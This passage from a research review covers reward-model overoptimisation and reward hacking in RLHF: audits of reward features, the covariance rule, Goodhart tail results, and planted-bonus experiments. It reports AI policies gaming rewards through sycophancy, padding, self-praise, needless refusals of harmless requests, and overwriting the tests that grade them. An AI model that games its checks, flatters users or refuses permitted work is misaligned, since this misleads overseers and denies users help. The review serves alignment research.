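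The activations came from a language model rather than a reward model, so the result is a warning about the method. It applies directly to rankings of features by activity, including those in SAFER and SteerRM. Measuring a feature's effect on the score partly addresses this problem, because a feature that merely occurs alongside quality may have no effect. But if the reward model rewards boxed answers, a feature that responds to boxes will affect the score and may still be mislabeled "good reasoning". Adding a box to a wrong solution would reveal the wrong label.

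### Reward in the reconstruction error

SteerRM illustrates the problem with w·e. When Sun and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the score changed by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points before they removed any features. Nadaf found average gaps of 4.5 to 9.4 points between chosen and rejected responses in a later version of the same Skywork model. The accuracy changes in SteerRM therefore combine the loss of e with the removal of ten features. Sun and colleagues report no run with the reconstruction alone or with ten random features removed. Still, the steady convergence as they removed more features suggests that the features account for much of the effect. Subtracting only the chosen features from the original activations would avoid the problem because it would keep e in place.

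A more general remedy is to train the autoencoder to preserve the score. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on (w·e)² to the reconstruction loss, at the layer just before the readout. This keeps the remainder's contribution to the score small, but a feature that points along w would also satisfy the penalty, so the labels still need testing.

Beigi and colleagues trained a new network rather than analysing an existing reward model. They compared a policy's responses before and after RLHF, and the network learned to infer the reward that would explain the change. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with those of the five reward models used in training. They then looked for features whose contributions were unusually high on responses known to exploit the reward. For length, they found 22 features in four groups: verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary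 caveats and list-like padding. The summed contribution of these features identified exploiting responses with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple length-based rule. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of an exploit, so it is of little use for exploits that nobody has noticed.

### Linear probes and tests on text

A linear probe is a simpler way to look inside the network. Researchers label responses for one attribute, such as hedging, and fit a direction p so that p·h predicts the label. Then w·p indicates whether the readout rewards that direction. A probe trains much faster than an autoencoder, which takes 8 to 24 hours for one layer by Nadaf's estimate. But it can find only attributes that someone has named, and its direction includes whatever else varied with the attribute in the labelled examples.

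Nadaf's concept directions, which come from contrasting pairs of responses, seem to have this second problem. In the Skywork model, the directions for confidence and hedging both point towards higher scores, with cosines of 0.26 and 0.25 to w, although confidence and hedging are opposites. Both directions presumably capture some other property of the examples. Adding each direction to the activations raised the score linearly, with a slope 2.8 to 3.0 times the cosine for all six concepts. If the directions were added close to the linear readout, the readout alone would produce that pattern, so the slopes are not independent evidence about the concepts.

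Sun and colleagues compared their features with a single direction, the average difference between Markdown and plain-text activations. Subtracting this direction at each layer lowered the six models' average accuracy to between 47.6 and 59.5 percent, and they conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features. The comparison is unfair to single directions because it subtracts the same vector from every response, including those with no formatting. At the final readout, this would lower all scores equally and leave the rankings unchanged. At earlier layers, the effect depends on how later layers process the shift. A better comparison would remove only the part of each response's activations that lies along the direction, as Fein and colleagues did for length.

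Unlike tests on text alone, removing a feature inside the network leaves the wording of a response unchanged. This avoids the side effects of a rewriter, but it can produce activations that no real text would. Researchers can also use features to check a rewrite, for example to see whether shortening a response removed its closing punctuation too. And they can measure the effect of a feature that nobody can describe, which WIMHF cannot do.

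The SAFER experiment is the clearest evidence that this information is useful in practice, since swapping the labels on pairs that GPT-4o-mini chose by reading the text hardly changed safety accuracy. But a stronger model or a better prompt might have chosen the pairs more effectively. Deciding whether a feature should affect the score as it does still requires judging the responses themselves, and for closed reward models, only the developers have the weights needed to measure that effect.

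## Why optimisation raises the unexplained part of the score

A reward model gives the training process a single number, so training makes higher-scoring responses more likely whether the extra points come from the named criteria or from the residual reward. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. This formula determines how much each part of the score rises.

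*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a short proof of this formula for a finite set of responses. Let π₀ be the starting policy, π* the policy in the formula, and Z the average of exp(r/β) under π₀. For any policy π, the quantity that training maximises equals

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β log Z is the same for every π. The last divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so only π* maximises the objective.

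### The covariance rule

Let λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means stronger optimisation and λ = 0 leaves the policy unchanged. If f is any feature of a response, such as its word count, its average under the optimal policy is

E_λ[f] = E₀[f exp(λr)] / E₀[exp(λr)],

where E₀ is an average over the starting policy's responses to one prompt. Differentiating with respect to λ gives

dE_λ[f] / dλ = E_λ[f r] − E_λ[f] E_λ[r] = Cov_λ(f, r).

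As λ increases, a feature's average therefore changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score under the current policy. Shapira and colleagues also derive the total change from the starting policy, which is Cov₀(f, exp(λr)) / E₀[exp(λr)]. For small λ this is approximately λ Cov₀(f, r).

In the sky example, let f be 1 for the Rayleigh answer and 0 for the vague one. The policy initially writes each answer half the time and the scores differ by 0.8, so the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. By the rule, the Rayleigh answer's share at λ = 1 should be about 70 percent, and the exact figure is 69 percent. By then the covariance has dropped to 0.17 because the policy's answers vary less. Extending the initial slope to λ = 10 would give an impossible share of 250 percent, so the starting covariance is useful only for estimating the first gains.

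The score r is the sum of s, the part that the named criteria predict, and the residual e. The average score rises at the rate Var_λ(r). If s and e are uncorrelated, then Cov(s, r) = Var(s) and Cov(e, r) = Var(e), so each part's share of the first gains equals its share of the within-prompt variance. For reward models in which the HelpSteer2 ratings leave 58 to 69 percent of that variance unexplained, the residual would account for the same share of the first gains, assuming that the policy's responses vary in the same way as those in the dataset. Between-prompt variance doesn't matter because prompt-level offsets don't affect the optimal policy.

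Least squares makes s and e uncorrelated only on average over the responses used in the fit, and only if the regression first removes each prompt's average. They may still be strongly correlated on a single prompt. For example, if the more correct responses to a prompt tend to be less flattering, correctness will rise more slowly than its variance suggests.

### Best-of-16

Best-of-N has no λ, but it divides its gains between the named part and the residual in a similar way. Suppose a policy generates 16 responses to a prompt, with scores that are independent draws from a normal distribution. The highest score will be, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the prompt's average. Suppose also that the named part accounts for 36 percent of the variance and the residual for 64 percent, and that the two are normal and uncorrelated. Their standard deviations are then 0.6 and 0.8 times that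 of the score.

Under these assumptions, a response with score r has an expected named part of 0.36r and an expected residual of 0.64r. The winner scores 1.77, so on average 0.64 points come from the named part and 1.13 from the residual. These are 1.06 standard deviations above the mean for the named part and 1.41 for the residual.

| Number of samples | Score | Named part, in its own standard deviations | Residual, in its own standard deviations |
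|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 2.59 |

Choosing the best of 16 responses by the named part of the score alone would raise that part by 1.77 of its own standard deviations. Choosing by the full score would raise it by 40 percent less.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) includes the same calculation for a score that is the sum of true reward and independent noise. If both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher score raises each in proportion to its variance. The true reward then always rises with the score, however strong the optimisation. So if the residual were pure normal noise, optimising the score would be wasteful but would never make responses worse.

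In the normal case, the KL-penalised optimum raises the average score by λσ², where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and the KL divergence is λ²σ²/2. The gain is therefore σ√(2KL), so doubling it takes four times the divergence. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.84 nats for N = 16 (nats are the unit when logarithms are natural).

### Where the variance shares stop applying

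If the scores are jointly normal, optimisation shifts their averages but not their variances or covariances, so the shares stay the same at every λ. Other distributions can behave very differently. Shapira and colleagues point out that rare responses with extremely high scores can reverse the direction in which a feature moves.

Suppose that half of a policy's responses correct the user's mistake and all score 1. The other half agree with the user, and of these 90 percent score 0 and 10 percent score 5. Agreeing responses average 0.5, so the starting covariance between agreement and the score is negative. At λ = 0.2 the share of agreeing responses falls from 50 to 49 percent, but at λ = 1 it is 85 percent. Best-of-N shows the same reversal. The share is 30 percent for N = 2, 56 percent for N = 16 and 96 percent for N = 64, because a larger sample is more likely to include an agreeing response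 that scores 5. A developer who tested only best-of-2 would conclude that this reward model discourages agreement. This is an example of what Lamparth and colleagues call the measurement-versus-optimization gap, the difference between a reward model's behaviour on a fixed set of test responses (the audit set) and its behaviour on the optimised policy's own responses.

A feature that never varies among the policy's responses has zero covariance with the score, so optimisation can't increase it. For example, a reward model may give extra points for triple spacing, but optimisation won't introduce it if the policy never writes triple spaces. The effect on a rare feature depends on the optimisation method. If one response in 10,000 has a feature that adds 2 points to an otherwise constant score, best-of-16 will encounter it on only 0.16 percent of prompts. With β at 0.2, however, the optimal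 policy multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(10), or about 22,000, and uses it in 69 percent of its responses. Training can reach that rate only if the policy happens to write a response with the feature and the reward model scores it. Each later update then starts from a policy that uses the feature more often.

A rise in the residual can also be a real improvement. In the best-of-16 example, suppose half the residual variance reflects qualities that people value but nobody named, such as tact, and the other half is error. The valued qualities, named and unnamed, then make up 68 percent of the variance and contribute 1.20 of the winner's 1.77 points. Noise in the ratings has a similar effect. The covariance rule shows how fast the residual will rise at first, but not how much of the rise is exploitation.

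### True reward rises and then falls

Measuring exploitation requires a true reward to compare with the score. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the responses with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

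Two formulas describe the gold score R as a function of d = √KL:

best-of-N: R = d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − γ log d)

Here α and γ are positive constants fitted separately for each method and each proxy, and R is measured relative to the starting policy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

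The fall was slower with larger reward models, which had a smaller γ. More preference data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would, but did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

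The curves are averages, and results for individual prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top response of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris and had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The top response of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge's.

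Independent normal noise can't make the true reward fall. By the covariance rule, the gold score under the KL-penalised optimum falls only when its covariance with the proxy score becomes negative, meaning that the policy's current responses tend to be worse when the proxy scores them higher. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

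These curves probably understate the problem in one respect, because the gold model is itself a reward model. If both models give bold text higher scores, adding it counts as a true improvement.

The formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward and found that this formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The rise and fall of the true reward therefore doesn't depend on an explicit score.

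In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and examined how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The highest gold score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for the square root of the number of comparisons. The logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well (0.990), so the data for that proxy can't distinguish the two logarithmic forms.

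They also prove an upper limit on the gain for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit σ√(2K) is the gain from the normal case again, but now it stops growing once K exceeds the logarithm. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only 37 percent. The theory is idealised, and the gold scores on the four prompts they examined were skewed rather than normal. They also selected or reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy.

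### Light and heavy tails

Whether optimisation helps also depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. They prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

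The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of scoring above it to c/t, while keeping everything else in proportion. The average score then rises by about c or more, and the divergence is roughly (c/t) log(c / (t P(U > t))). The table gives the exact divergence for c = 10, where the starting probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−t) in the light-tailed case.

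| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 9.99 |

In every row, the average score rises by at least 10 points. The divergence needed for this shrinks towards zero with the heavy tail but stays near 10 nats with the light tail. If V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the starting policy can't have a much higher average V, so nearly all of the gain in score must be error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but whether training produces one depends on how the training proceeds.

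If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without bound as β approaches zero. Because V and X are independent and exp(λ(V + X)) = exp(λV) exp(λX), the error's factor cancels from the distribution of V, leaving V's starting distribution reweighted by exp(λV). Larger errors then account for more of the divergence but don't lower V at a given β. The cancellation requires the average of exp(λX) to be finite, and it is infinite for a heavy-tailed positive error.

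Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normal. The smaller model's scores for random tokens were too, but Starling's were ambiguous. They also searched automatically for token sequences with high Starling scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1 percent of responses would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points, at a divergence of about 13 nats.

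This is fairly good evidence that heavy tails do not affect ordinary use of these two models. It is weaker evidence about strong optimisation, because 16,000 samples give little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. A light-tailed score also suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

Later work has mostly had to create heavy tails artificially. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that public reward models often appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore raised the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping its sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the transformed scores. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. It was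 much steadier with higher-order Rényi divergences, which penalise large increases in a response's probability more heavily. The transformation leaves every ranking unchanged, so the harm came entirely from the sizes of the gaps between scores.

The shape of the tail may also differ between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates it separately for each prompt, on the grounds that rare, extreme scores can largely determine which responses a method selects.

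### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light tails, something else must explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that errors are not independent of quality. Light tails no longer guarantee unlimited improvement in that case, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. In their example, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. A score of 6 then requires either a response of extraordinary quality or an ordinary response with an error of about three standard deviations, which is far more common. As the score threshold rises, the average V of the responses above it therefore approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but responses with V close to 1 need a smaller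 error to pass a high threshold, so they come to dominate.)

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply this idea to questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-N helps at first and eventually picks a wrong answer almost every time. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

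N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With means of 1 and 0, σ_c = 1 and σ_w = 1.3, this is about 260 samples. Lowering σ_w to 1.2 raises it to about 270,000. A small difference in spread can therefore determine whether a developer ever sees the failure. The formula gives only the approximate scale.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested these predictions on simulated scores with up to 512 samples. With independent normal errors, the true reward of the selected response kept improving as the number of samples grew. With exponential-tailed errors it levelled off, and with sufficiently heavy tails it fell. Normal errors that were largest for the worst responses could make best-of-N worse than picking at random. In one of the simulations where best-of-N failed, the reward model still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

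Such failures were rare with real reward models. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, using public sets of 32 responses per prompt, and the failures they found were all in code generation. They also tested four reward models on maths problems, with 256 answers per problem. When the reward models were given the question, accuracy never clearly fell as N grew. When one was given only the answers on the harder problem set, its accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256. These results cover tasks with checkable answers and at most a few hundred samples, so they don't conflict with the falls that Gao and colleagues found with smaller proxies and a different kind of true reward.

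Gui and colleagues also show why a reward model's average performance is a poor predictor of how it performs under strong selection. At N = 64, about half of the winning responses come from the top 1 percent of scores for their prompt. A fault confined to that top 1 percent has little effect until N approaches 100. The R² from a regression on named ratings has the same weakness, because it averages over responses of every score. HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, too few to show what makes up the score of the best response out of 64.

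## Do unexplained features predict what trained models exploit?

A full test starts before training. Researchers measure how each candidate feature changes a reward model's score on responses from the starting policy, then record which features they expect to spread, by how much, and which they expect to stay rare. They then train a policy against that score and count the features in its new responses. The list has to include features that should stay rare, because otherwise predicting that every feature will spread would look accurate. Several seeds and a comparison policy trained on a different reward would show which changes come from chance or from training in general. Nadaf built the distortion index in reward-lens for this kind of forecast but has yet to check it against a trained policy. Much of the other evidence starts with a trained model that already has an odd habit.

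### Habits traced back to a reward

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become strangely overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

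The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found the cause. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language, accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Its responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other ChatGPT responses. The instructions explained part of this difference. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained either word with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

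An audit could have made the same comparison before training, using only the scores and two words, but someone would have had to think of checking for goblins. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the word from that of the playful writing around it, because OpenAI compared existing outputs and did not add or remove mentions of the creatures.

It also would not have shown that the habit would spread beyond the Nerdy instructions. Training applied the reward only under those instructions, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which some rewarded outputs contain the tic, developers reuse model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model becomes even more likely to produce it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified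 raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the mentions.

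Sycophancy had more serious consequences in GPT-4o, where OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's explanation, cited by Shapira and colleagues, was that post-training gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. This fits the evidence that reward models often favour agreement, but the explanation came after the rollback, so it can't show that an audit would have predicted the problem.

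Production cases are also a biased sample, because companies investigate the habits that spread. The Nerdy reward may have favoured many other words just as strongly, but if those words didn't spread, nobody would have had a reason to look for them.

### Recovering the reward from a trained policy

IR³, the method that infers a reward by comparing a policy's responses before and after RLHF, also works backwards. Beigi and colleagues start from the formula for the optimal policy, which implies that responses that became more common must have scored well. Calculating the reward directly from this formula would require a sum over every possible response, so they train a network on an easier task. For each prompt it sees one response from the trained policy and four from the original, gives each a score R, and assigns response i the following probability of being the trained policy's:

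P(i) = e^(R_i) / (e^(R_0) + e^(R_1) + e^(R_2) + e^(R_3) + e^(R_4)).

If the trained policy's response scores 2 and the other four score 0, this probability is 0.65, compared with 0.2 for a random guess. Training raises this probability across many prompts, so the scores come to reflect whatever distinguishes the trained policy's responses from the original's. The difficult sum is the same for all five responses, so it cancels.

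The reconstructed and real rewards agree well on the highest-scoring responses, which matter most for exploitation. Their top 10 percent of responses overlapped by 89 to 93 percent. Beigi and colleagues also trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards. With GPT-4 as the judge, the new policies' responses won 46 to 49 percent of comparisons with those of the original trained policies, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

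To find the features involved in exploitation, the method splits the reconstructed score into sparse autoencoder features and compares each feature's contribution on two sets of responses. Let H be a feature's average contribution to the score on responses that exploit the reward, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of its contribution on ordinary responses. The method flags the feature if H is positive and (H − μ) / σ is above 2. Without this comparison, it would also flag a feature for general helpfulness, which adds to the score of every good response.

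For needless refusals, the method flagged 19 features in three groups: refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases. Their combined contribution identified exploiting responses with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.71 for the reward score alone. Penalising the flagged features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, so the features evidently help to cause the needless refusals. Refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 percent.

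IR³ does not forecast what a policy will exploit, because its network learns from a policy that has finished training. Different rewards can also produce the same policy, so a good reconstruction of the reward may still differ from the original. Researchers could test IR³'s predictive value by using it to flag features in one training run and predicting which of them will spread in a second run against the same reward model.

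### A preference planted in the data

Researchers who plant a preference know before training begins what a policy could exploit. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) did this in *Behavioral Canaries* to help outsiders detect whether a company trains on documents that users upload. In 1 percent of the examples, they added a marker to the document, included an instruction in the question to insert a certain pattern whenever the marker appears, and put the pattern in the answer. The patterns were emoji, runs of punctuation and made-up uppercase "signatures". Simulated feedback then favoured answers with the pattern, but only if the document had the marker.

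Chen and colleagues trained 100 policies on each of two datasets, RepliQA (questions about documents) and QMSum (meeting summaries). Half of the training runs included the documents, so only those policies could learn the link between marker and pattern. The reward models learned this link, scoring the patterned answer 0.48 points higher on RepliQA and 0.53 higher on QMSum when the marker was present. In the trained policies, the marker raised the log-probability of the pattern by only about 0.08 and 0.12, which makes the pattern 8 to 13 percent more likely. Chen and colleagues divide these increases by the score gaps and conclude that about 17 to 23 percent of the reward model's bias reached the policy.

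That percentage is only a rough guide, because it divides a log-probability by a score and so depends on the scale of the scores. The formula for the optimal policy gives a more meaningful comparison. Some of the runs used a β of 0.04, at which a score gap of 0.48 between two answers to one prompt should change the log of their odds by 12. The policies changed by less than a hundredth of that. The measurement may explain part of the shortfall, because it compares the same answer under two prompts, and score differences between prompts don't affect the optimal policy. The policies also trained for only one pass through the data and probably stopped well short of the optimum. A forecast based on the formula would therefore have predicted the right direction but a change far too large.

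Even the direction was clear only on average. A detection threshold that flagged 10 percent of the unaffected policies flagged 67 percent of the affected policies on RepliQA and 60 percent on QMSum. The other affected policies showed no detectable change, though they had trained on data with the same kind of planted preference. Chen and colleagues attribute this variation to chance in training both the reward models and the policies.

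The effect was also weaker when the planted examples made up only 0.5 percent of the data, and close to zero at 0.1 percent. The choice between PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, made no clear difference. The type of pattern mattered more. Signatures produced the strongest effect and punctuation the weakest.

Some patterns, such as single rare symbols, failed because the starting policy almost never wrote them, so training had nothing to reinforce. With a common string such as "VERIFIED:", the problem was that the reward model barely distinguished the cases where it should count from those where it shouldn't. The instruction in the question was partly meant to get the policy to produce the pattern at all. When an ordinary reward model has a spurious feature, no instruction prompts the policy to produce it, so it must appear by chance.

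### Bonuses planted in the score

Researchers can also add the preference straight to the score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did so in a type of training where a language model grades each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The reward was

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus.

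An ordinary judge gave the clean score. The bonus was 1 if a second judge detected the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The researchers recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the reward rose but the clean score did not.

The four planted features were specific words, a tone marked by blessing phrases, praise of the response's own quality, and a rigid format. Each feature had a separate training run for each of two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, for a total of eight runs of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. Exploitation counted as having begun once the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature was common among the highest-scoring responses.

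| Task | Planted feature | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio with task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Tone | Did not begin | – |
| Health | Format | Did not begin | – |

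All eight features earned the same bonus, so their effect on the score can't explain the differences. The odds ratio explains some of them. It compares the odds of finding the feature in responses that succeeded at the task with the odds in those that failed, during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means that the feature tends to accompany success. Across the six runs with exploitation, a higher odds ratio went with an earlier start (rank correlation −0.83). Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task itself reinforces a feature that occurs in good responses, but works against a feature like self-praise, which was more common in failed ones. Because the odds ratio comes from the same run, it is more an early warning than a forecast, and the correlation rests on only six runs.

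Wang and colleagues attribute the two runs without exploitation to the rarity of blessings in answers to instructions and of rigid formats in health advice. The model wrote blessings in 98.7 percent of trials when asked, so what a model can do on request is a poor guide to what it will produce during training.

The format was different because the model had difficulty producing it. When asked to use the format, the model met the requirements in only 66 percent of trials, and the format spread slowly in the instruction task. The size of the bonus made little difference. The format appeared in 20 percent of high-scoring responses by about step 170 and in 30 percent by about step 311, whether the bonus was worth 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0 points. In the health task, a larger bonus did make specific words spread faster. They reached 20 percent at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3 points and at step 80 with a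 bonus of 1.0.

How soon exploitation appeared predicted poorly how much damage it did. Self-praise took longest to appear on both tasks but did the most harm. It lowered accuracy on an instruction-following benchmark to 23.7 percent, compared with 33.3 percent after training without a bonus, and lowered the score on HealthBench, a test of health advice, from 47.4 to 36.1.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tests the effect of rarity directly. In each run, the company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for a different word.

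| Rewarded word | Share of responses with the word before training | Steps until half the responses had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

By step 100, "Tuesday" was in 47.7 percent of the stories and still rising. Rarity delayed exploitation but did not prevent it, so the two features that models did not exploit in the rubric experiments might have spread in longer runs. The order of the rarest words is less certain than it appears in the table, because their percentages match counts of one, two and three in 640 stories. One more "Tuesday" would have doubled its measured frequency.

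A longer run is more likely to find a rare feature. A run of 100 steps with 128 responses each produces 12,800 responses, so a feature that occurs once in a million responses would probably never appear. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, suggests estimating such small probabilities by importance sampling, which draws responses from a source that produces the exploit more often and then weights them to correct for the difference. But the same exploit can appear in many different texts, and the estimate will be too low if the source covers only some of them.

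In another set of runs, Prime Intellect kept the same prompts and hidden reward but changed how it graded the visible task. The hidden word was "silver", and the task was to write a short text that met up to nine constraints, such as using no commas.

| Grading of the visible task | Steps until half the responses had "silver" |
|---|---|
| Must meet every constraint (almost never achieved) | 38 |
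| Only the easiest constraint counts (always achieved) | 47 |
| Any one constraint is enough (always achieved) | 51 |
| Average over all constraints | 58 |
| Average over seven constraints | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the policy couldn't improve its visible score, either because the task was too hard or because the score was already perfect. In those cases only the hidden reward distinguished responses. Adding a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" breaks, also made exploitation easier. An audit would have predicted the reverse, because using the word under that rule lowers the visible score. Prime Intellect attributes the result to the rule limiting how far the visible score could rise, which left the hidden reward as the only way to gain. These results come from one small model, and the company does not report repeated runs, so differences of a few steps may be noise.

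### Forecasts made before optimisation

Shapira and colleagues did make their measurements first. They compared a reward model's scores for responses that agreed with users' false beliefs and responses that corrected them, then divided the prompts by which kind scored higher on average. They forecast that optimization would increase agreement in one group and reduce it in the other. To test this, they applied best-of-N sampling to ordinary responses from an instruction-tuned model. As N increased, the share of winning responses that agreed with the user rose in the group where agreement had scored higher and fell in the other group. The forecasts were based on scores for another model's responses, so they carried over from one model's writing to another's.

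The test was fairly easy to pass. If agreeing responses score higher on average, the highest-scoring response will usually be one of them, unless a few extreme scores among the other responses change the result. The forecasts also covered only the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues report that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning with PPO than before, but they make this comparison over all prompts together, so it is unclear whether the increase came from the prompts where they expected it.

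Best-of-N results do not always predict the effects of training. In the poem test by Sharma and colleagues, best-of-N sampling reduced sycophancy but reinforcement learning increased it.

The evidence on length is more encouraging. In the three settings that Singhal and colleagues studied, the more strongly a reward model's scores correlated with length, the more responses grew in percentage terms after training. With only three settings, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

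The most accurate forecasts of real training runs concern policies that exploit a reward computed by running their code, rather than a reward model. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicted the first training step at which at least half of a policy's sampled solutions would cheat, for example by overwriting the tests that check them.

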